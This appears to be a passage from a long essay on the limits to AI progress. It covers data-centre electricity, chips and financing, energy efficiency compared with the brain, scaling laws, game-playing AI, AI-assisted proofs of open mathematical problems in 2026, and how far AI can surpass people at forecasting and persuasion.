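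Developers could already build a model with 100 trillion parameters, which would take up 100,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). About a hundred of the newer systems could hold the model. Developers choose smaller models because larger ones take more computation to train and are slower to answer.

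### A gigawatt of brains

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 came next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. They exclude cooling, which would bring New Carlisle's total to roughly 1,240 megawatts.

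The brain runs on about 20 watts, so one gigawatt would power a very large number of brains:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts = 50,000,000 brains

A gigawatt data centre may not do the work of 50 million minds, because chips and brains may do very different amounts of thinking with the same energy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so it could support about 10²² FLOP a second. That matches the computation of 10 million brains if each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 100 million if each performs 10¹⁴, and 10,000 if each performs 10¹⁸.

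Even these figures are too high, because they assume that all the power reaches the chips and that the chips always run at full speed. The chips receive less than half of an AI data centre's power, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A system that did as much arithmetic as a brain also would not necessarily have the brain's abilities.

### Electricity

The record for the power of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By comparison, human brains took about two million years to triple in size.

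Growth in the power capacity of the largest sites may already be slowing. Microsoft expects to finish the largest site now under construction, in Wisconsin, in the spring of 2028. It will have about 2,263 megawatts, a little over twice the current record, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Another company could build something larger by then, since the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

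Power companies usually need longer than that. The IEA reports that getting a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, while a gas turbine takes about five years and a transformer two to three. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity and struggles mainly to deliver it to the right places. Data centres also face shortages of skilled labour and opposition from local residents, as Martucci (2026) describes in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

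Developers have found ways around some of these delays. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. But a site that relies on its own gas supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and turbines are scarce. Data centres could also use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their annual use by 0.25 percent in this way could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the US grid.

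Total electricity is a less serious problem, at least in large countries. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average American generating capacity, but it would be about half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

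A single site may eventually need more electricity than any one power station can supply. The largest station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, and training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Ostrovsky expects companies to respond by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable. The need for electricity slows the growth of AI and influences where companies build, but nothing suggests it will stop that growth soon.

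### Chips and memory

A data centre with enough power still needs chips, and in 2026 the scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. A gigabyte of it takes three times as much factory capacity to produce as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. The IEA cites an estimate that, through 2027, current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, or roughly 24 more sites the size of New Carlisle.

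A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Chipmakers also depend on helium to cool their equipment. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until a war in the Middle East disrupted production in 2026, and manufacturers have had to rely on stockpiles and other suppliers.

These shortages limit how many chips companies can add each year, but they don't cap the total. A developer can also grow faster than the industry by buying a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers.

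### Money

A leading AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or $40 billion to $50 billion for one gigawatt. According to the IEA, this is five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station. A gigawatt of electricity for a full year costs about $880 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the equipment lasts five years, electricity makes up only about a tenth of the combined cost. Ostrovsky infers that companies willing to pay for chips will probably find a way to pay for power.

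Leading data-centre companies have announced $715 billion of investment for 2026, more than the whole American energy sector invests in a year. Even the richest technology companies cannot fund this from their earnings and increasingly have to borrow, so growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn the money back.

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near future, and bases its case on Anthropic. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Much of this lending was possible because Google and Broadcom, which profit from selling the chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without such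 a promise, at 8.5 percent interest instead of the 5.75 percent on most of the supported debt.

These deals are good evidence that money was available in 2026, but not that it will remain available if AI companies' revenue disappoints. Spending also can't keep doubling forever. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent, and six more doublings would bring it to 90 percent. Money is therefore the limit most likely to stop AI's growth altogether, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

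### Heat and distance

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could use as much power at its peak as 65 households. Cooling systems will have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. They pump liquid through metal plates next to the chips, then pass the heat to water that carries it outdoors.

Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack chips together, but not how many they can use. If a machine shrank to a tenth of its size in every direction but used the same power, it would have a hundredth of the surface to lose heat through. Spreading the chips out solves this, but signals then have to travel further.

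An AI system spread across several countries could exchange signals about as quickly as a human brain does. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, while signals between the two halves of a brain take 3 to 300 milliseconds. A machine meant to think thousands of times faster than a brain would have to be much more compact.

Moving data also takes energy. Cannell considers a model with as many connections as the brain, stored in memory about 3 centimetres from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He estimates that reading every connection once would take almost 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power, so a gigawatt could run only about 3,300 such models. The brain avoids this because each synapse stores the strength of a connection and uses it in the same place, so only the neurons'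 signals have to travel far.

If 1,000 copies of the model shared each reading of the connections, each copy would need only 300 watts for this purpose. But the copies would all have to use the same parameters, so they could not each learn different things. Better chips help only to a limited extent, because halving the width of a chip's components makes room for four times as many transistors but, at best, only twice as many wires to the memory outside. Moving data therefore makes large models slower and more expensive to run, though we know of no size at which it would prevent further growth.

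### Landauer's limit

Better engineering can reduce the heat a computer produces, but for ordinary computers physics sets a minimum. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever its value was before. The old value is then gone from the computer's memory. The laws of physics don't allow information simply to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings, and this releases heat. The smallest possible amount is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

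minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

The limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has yet built a practical one.

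### How much room is left?

Davidson and colleagues used Landauer's limit in a 2025 estimate of how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. They measured progress in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method halves the computation a task requires, effective compute doubles.

For software, they began with their estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. They assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, then unreleased, with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP was as useful to GPT-6 as to a person, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Davidson estimated that improving on the brain would add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

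If each FLOP erases about 10 bits, as one estimate assumes, Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of those orders of magnitude are possible with current kinds of chip.

Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, according to one estimate. In that estimate, AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also increase the energy people capture by a factor of 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's energy in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

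The table shows how long each kind of progress would take to reach these limits if recent trends continued. Yudkowsky and Soares give the trends for software and chips in *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to their book. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result halved every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, and report that leading AI hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The production trend comes from Ostrovsky, who found that AI data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year.

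| Source of progress | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Time at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | 29 years |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 41 years |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | about 5 | 17 years |

Together these come to 24 orders of magnitude, compared with half an order of magnitude between chimpanzee and human brains. But Davidson and colleagues call their work a "rough research note" and say they are "less confident in its methods and conclusions". They also leave out obstacles such as regulation, and warn that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit.

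The software estimate is the largest and least certain. More than half of it comes from Davidson's figure for improving on the brain, which he had not yet published. The assumption that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train also looks too high. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used 200 times less, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If GPT-6 took about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the recent industry trend suggests, the midpoint would fall from 13 to just under 12.

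AI has already used some of the room for production. It now uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of 31 gigawatts. That is nearly 1 percent of the world's average electricity use, so reaching 10 to 30 percent would now take only about a 10- to 30-fold increase. Reaching the solar estimate would also require capturing much of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Still, if the total were ten orders of magnitude too high, 14 orders of magnitude would remain.

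### Is the brain already near the limit?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that computers could become far more efficient than the brain. He put the brain at "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit", partly because neurons have to pump thousands of ions after every spike. He also argued that evolution has had little time to refine human intelligence, whereas the protein that makes the body's chemical fuel is over 1.5 billion years old and close to perfectly efficient.

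Cannell quotes and rejects this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size. Landauer's formula gives the energy for a switch that is either infinitely slow or wrong half the time, and a reliable switch needs about 50 times as much. Signals also use energy along every nanometre of wiring, and the brain is mostly wiring. Cannell calculates that reliable signalling along all of it would take at least about 1 watt.

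He also argues that a synapse does much more than flip a switch, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The precision of that multiplication depends on how many charged particles cross the membrane. By his estimate, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. At that rate the brain's synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt, so the minimum for the whole brain is not far below the 10 watts he thinks it uses.

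Most of the disagreement is over the minimum energy needed for one multiplication. Cannell's 100,000 particles use about 10,000 electronvolts (an electronvolt is a very small unit of energy). Davidson and colleagues' 10 erased bits would use about 0.18 electronvolts, roughly 55,000 times less. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of about 600,000, close to Yudkowsky's half a million.

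Cannell's estimate is the better guide to machines that engineers know how to build. A real multiplier contains many transistors and wires, and he calculates that a digital one with 8-bit precision would need about as much energy as a synapse. But he assumes that thinking takes as many multiplications as the brain performs, at about the same precision, and does not examine whether better software could use fewer. The brain could therefore be close to the efficiency limit for its own way of computing and still use more energy than thinking requires.

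The dispute matters for how quickly AI could pull ahead after matching people. Cannell reckons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI reached the human level. If the brain is close to the limit, developers would use up most of the possible hardware improvement just to catch up. Estimates for the near future differ less. Cannell thinks chips are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and Davidson and colleagues put the gap at about two for current kinds of chip.

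### Using more power

An AI does not need to be as efficient as a brain to outperform one. One reader replied to Cannell that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Another pointed out that an AI could be the size of a factory. Cannell accepts that energy will not tightly limit the first AI systems to match people, though he expects energy to become a larger share of their cost.

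The table shows what it would take to run one machine that did the work of a single brain, at different levels of efficiency and assuming electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Energy use compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 watts | $0.002 | 50 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 20 kilowatts | $2 | 50,000 |
| 1 million times as much | 20 megawatts | $2,000 | 50 |

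Developers could also use the extra power for speed. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine running a million times as fast as a brain would use about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of what New Carlisle can draw. At the size of a brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. It would have to be much larger to stay cool, but signals would then take longer to cross it, so it could not run a million times as fast.

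Efficiency still determines which jobs are worth giving to an AI. If hardware costs about ten times as much as electricity, a machine that used 1,000 times as much energy as a brain would cost roughly $20 an hour to run, less than many skilled workers earn. One that used a million times as much energy as a brain would cost about $20,000 an hour. That would be too expensive for answering email, but a company might well pay it for a few weeks of work on a new drug.

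## Does ability keep rising with scale beyond the human level?

Developers may one day give AI systems trillions of times as much effective compute as they have today, but this matters only if it makes the systems more capable. The argument's fourth premise is that it does, even after AI has passed the human level. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay in The Technium that predates today's language models. He asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us", and objects that the resources going into AI have grown exponentially while its performance has not.

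### Scaling laws

Each extra unit of compute does usually add less than the one before. Researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A simple one relates a model's error to its training compute:

error = floor + A × compute^(−α)

For a language model, the error depends on how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. A probability of one half counts as an error of one bit, and a probability of one quarter as two bits. The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can be certain how a sentence that starts "My sister's name is" will end. The rest is reducible. The constant A sets its overall size, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

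In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models. Other models and methods give different values, but 0.05 is a useful illustration.

| Increase in compute | Reducible error that remains |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 95% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
| 100 trillion times | 20% |

If brains followed this formula, with size standing in for compute, the threefold increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans would remove only about 5 percent of the reducible error. Humans also spend longer learning, but even a tenfold increase in lifetime computation would remove only 11 percent. Either small drops in error can bring large new abilities, or brain size alone does not explain the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans.

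Small drops in the error rate can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Someone who gets 1 percent of steps wrong will complete the proof about 0.66 percent of the time, and halving the error rate raises this to 8 percent. But removing a twentieth of the errors raises it only to 0.85 percent, which is too small a gain to explain the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and a physicist. This fits the evidence that culture explains much of that difference. Another possibility is that brains have a much larger scaling exponent than language models, though nobody has measured it. With an exponent of 0.5, tripling the size of the brain would remove 42 percent of the reducible error.

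Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. The returns to this test-time compute diminish as well. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test for AI systems, notes that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose linearly as test-time compute rose exponentially. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that charts of such results can mislead because they mark compute on a logarithmic scale. Each step along that axis multiplies the compute used, so diminishing returns can look like healthy progress.

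Progress can stay steady over time even with diminishing returns to compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows tenfold every 17 months. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, that gain arrives every 17 months for as long as developers can pay for the added compute.

### Games

Human ability is clearly not the upper limit in board games. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Machines have kept improving at both games since then.

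In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured how playing strength depends on compute. He trained many small AI systems to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Once a system had enough training to do better than chance, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A system with a lead that large should win about 95 percent of its games.

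Ability stopped rising at perfect play, which no amount of compute can improve on. Computers can already play Hex perfectly on the small boards that Jones used. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The ceiling therefore depended on the difficulty of the game, not on how well people play it.

Chess programs may be close to their ceiling. The best are rated above 3,600 on lists based on games between computers. Vinding cites about the same rating for a perfect player, although ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable. Top programs draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments start games from lopsided positions to get more wins. Draughts has no room left for improvement. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads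 to a draw.

Progress in these games came from better methods as well as greater scale. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, but its neural network was much better at selecting moves worth examining. Jones also found that a program given ten times as much training compute could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during the game.

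A program can be far better than people on average and still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the program's strategy and used it to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical research is more open-ended than a board game, and in the second half of 2026 AI solved prominent open problems much faster than people had. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in those six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had previously solved about 1 percent of the top 300 each year, while AI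 systems, some working with people, solved almost a third of them in half a year.

The run began in May with the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows only very slightly faster than *n*, as it does when the points form a suitable square grid. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with many more pairs. Will Sawin worked out from the model's proof that the maximum grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1.014. The best proven upper limit is *n* to the power 4/3, so the exact growth rate is still unknown.

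In July, Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, did the work that led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of coordinates into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if a certain measure of how such a map stretches space is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed by computer that a three-dimensional map breaks this rule (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Terence Tao observes that anyone can verify the map very quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026).

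The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies in a vertical strip of the plane, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on the strip's centre line. AI closed in on the hypothesis over about three months:

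- In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros that must lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. It went through 650 failed ideas and used 60 sub-agents, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.
- In October an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver.
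- On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

These results also show that progress on a mathematical problem can have a ceiling. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x* to the power 7/8, which is about 10²¹ when *x* is 10²⁴. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to roughly the square root of *x*, or 10¹² for the same *x*. No proof can lower the power below that, because many zeros do lie on the line. But mathematics as a whole has no equivalent of perfect play, since there is always another theorem to prove. For example, P versus NP, the question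 of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open.

### How much came from scale?

The unit distance proof needed surprisingly little computation. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) estimated that it cost less than $100. He started from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning that OpenAI published, and assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens, and that each million tokens cost no more than $50. AI companies could easily have spent $100 on the problem a year earlier, so a better model probably made the difference. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special system for searching proofs. It had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so the total cost would include many failed attempts.

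In October OpenAI released results from a similar approach on a larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average. The result about the zeta function was an exception and probably took much more.

OpenAI needed enormous scale for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents working at once proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, which would take a person nearly 800 years to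 read without stopping. Binder estimates that this cost $2.7 million, compared with an average of $110 for nine more typical problems.

Even this result did not come from scale alone. OpenAI had just trained a much stronger model and switched the agents to an improved version partway through. Its researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems. They also passed the best ideas from group to group. Without this direction, ten thousand copies might have spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

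The Riemann proof also depended heavily on a human expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he chose the plan of combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He writes that Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him, and "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these months of guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used, which Grey Enlightenment (2026) complains about in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*.

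Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro, a model from the first half of 2026, solves about 0.4 percent of minor open problems on the first try. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 0.4 percent chance of success, 1,000 attempts per problem would solve 98 percent of them. If the model could instead solve a particular 0.4 percent of problems and none of the others, extra attempts would achieve nothing. Rybin thinks the second case is mostly what happens. He also finds that one longer chain of reasoning improves results more than many short attempts with the same total compute. Both points suggest that developers can't match a better model just by running more copies of a weaker one.

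Models improve through both more training compute and better methods, and the companies publish too little for outsiders to separate the two. As a rough guide, the scaling formula with an exponent of 0.05 predicts that a fivefold increase in compute removes only 8 percent of the reducible error. Mathematical ability grew so much in a year that either small drops in error matter a great deal in mathematics or better methods produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning probably contributed, and Rybin argues that it allows models to go beyond human styles of proof.

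It is harder to say whether the models think better than the best mathematicians or simply try harder. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so few of them had searched for a counterexample. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* likewise describes the result as a continuation of earlier progress. Persistence was a more convincing explanation in May than it is now. Binder finds that counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade. And generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If persistence is still AI's main advantage, it has proved to be a very valuable one.

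Mathematics may still be unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof. ARC Prize argued that accuracy keeps rising with test-time compute as long as something outside the model can recognise a correct answer. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams (2026) considers that possible in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but also imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems and still struggles to plan a wedding.

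### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is a poor guide to most important tasks. In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", they argue that human limits rarely matter so much in real-world tasks that AI can far surpass us. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

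Forecasting might have little room for improvement. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. Researchers often grade forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The best possible forecaster answers 30 percent and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who answers 40 percent scores 0.22. The better forecaster's advantage is barely visible because most of the score comes from chance.

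The evidence on forecasting so far is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view but doesn't prove it. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 on its benchmark, where lower is better, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction, scored 0.081. Models were improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in about a year. That would not settle the matter, because the claim is about how far AI can surpass trained people.

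The Riemann proof surprised both people and AI. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Alpöge's timeline shows that he and Claude finished the main argument on 16 November, four days before the announcement. Anyone who knew that could have forecast the proof very well without being especially clever. These forecasters mainly lacked information, although Claude might have done better if it had asked why someone was posing the question.

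AI has already beaten some people at persuasion. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where there was a difference. But the human debaters were ordinary volunteers, not lawyers or campaigners, so the study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about trained people.

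A much larger experiment suggests that scale alone adds little persuasive power. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how far conversations with 19 language models shifted the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute moved opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more, so at that rate a further 16 points would take ten billion times as much compute. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive versions also made more false statements.

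People can also refuse to listen, and changing an opinion in a survey is much easier than getting someone to act against their own interests. An AI may therefore have little room to outdo a skilled human persuader in a single conversation. But it can hold millions of conversations at once, so it could still influence far more people than any human could.

### Weather and the limits of prediction

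A forecast can fail because the forecaster isn't good enough or because nobody could have done better. Weather prediction lets us distinguish the two. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that we can't predict the weather more than three days ahead, and that an AI a thousand times smarter than us would do no better.

Forecasts of large weather systems are useful for about ten days, not three, and better methods have kept extending that range. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast made forecasts up to ten days ahead that were more accurate than the leading conventional system's on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. GraphCast learned from the same kind of historical data that people already had, so some of the earlier error came from earlier forecasting methods rather than from the atmosphere being unpredictable.

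But the broader point about chaos is right. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. If these errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate would add about five days of useful forecasts. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues arrived at a similar figure in 2019 using detailed computer models. They also found that further tenfold improvements would not each add five days, because errors at the scale of a single thunderstorm grow much faster. Even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements, they found that day-to-day weather could be forecast only about two weeks ahead, a limit that more intelligence can't extend.

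Elections and wars probably have similar limits, although nobody has calculated them. Within those limits, AI could still improve forecasts by collecting better information, as a weather service does by launching another satellite. It could also gain a lot by using a small advantage many times. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets.

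A limit on how accurately events can be predicted restricts how far AI can outdo people at forecasting, but not necessarily at engineering, where the aim is often to make the outcome depend less on luck. For example, a builder can put up a roof without knowing which days it will rain.

### AI's inefficient start

AI matched human ability at most tasks only after using far more electricity and text than any brain does. Going well beyond that level might therefore take more than anyone can supply. Under the formula, with an exponent of 0.05, each halving of the reducible error requires about a million times as much compute as the last.

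The usual reply is that a scaling law describes one way of building AI, and better methods change the law. One commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites an estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in about five and a half years, compared with about eight and a half without better algorithms.

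The post answers that neural networks of the kind used for recognising images date from the 1980s, and that researchers would probably have found any huge improvement by now. This answer is less convincing now. The post predicts that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know, but in mathematics AI has already gone further, with methods that researchers developed long after the 1980s.

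Once a model is trained, it may also use less energy than a human brain to solve the same problem. Binder estimates that solving a typical open problem took AI about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the 10¹³ FLOP per joule that today's chips can achieve, this takes about 0.75 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Binder's low estimate of the human effort is the work needed for one research paper, or 0.37 years. That is about 740 working hours, during which a 20-watt brain uses about 15 kilowatt-hours. Even at a tenth of that chip efficiency, the AI would use about half as much energy as the brain.

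This leaves out training, which is where AI is inefficient. A training run as large as Grok 4's takes as much compute as solving 19 million such problems. But developers train a model once and then use it for all kinds of work, while every new mathematician needs a separate education.

Data is a harder problem, because it is unclear how quickly AI's need for it is falling. Mathematics partly avoids the problem, because a model can attempt a new proof, have a computer check it and learn from the result, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that this works only where a computer can simulate the whole task, and that robots trained in simulation often fail in real rooms. In medicine or politics, a model has to wait for patients to recover or voters to vote, so AI's need for many examples could hold it back there long after it has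 surpassed people in mathematics.
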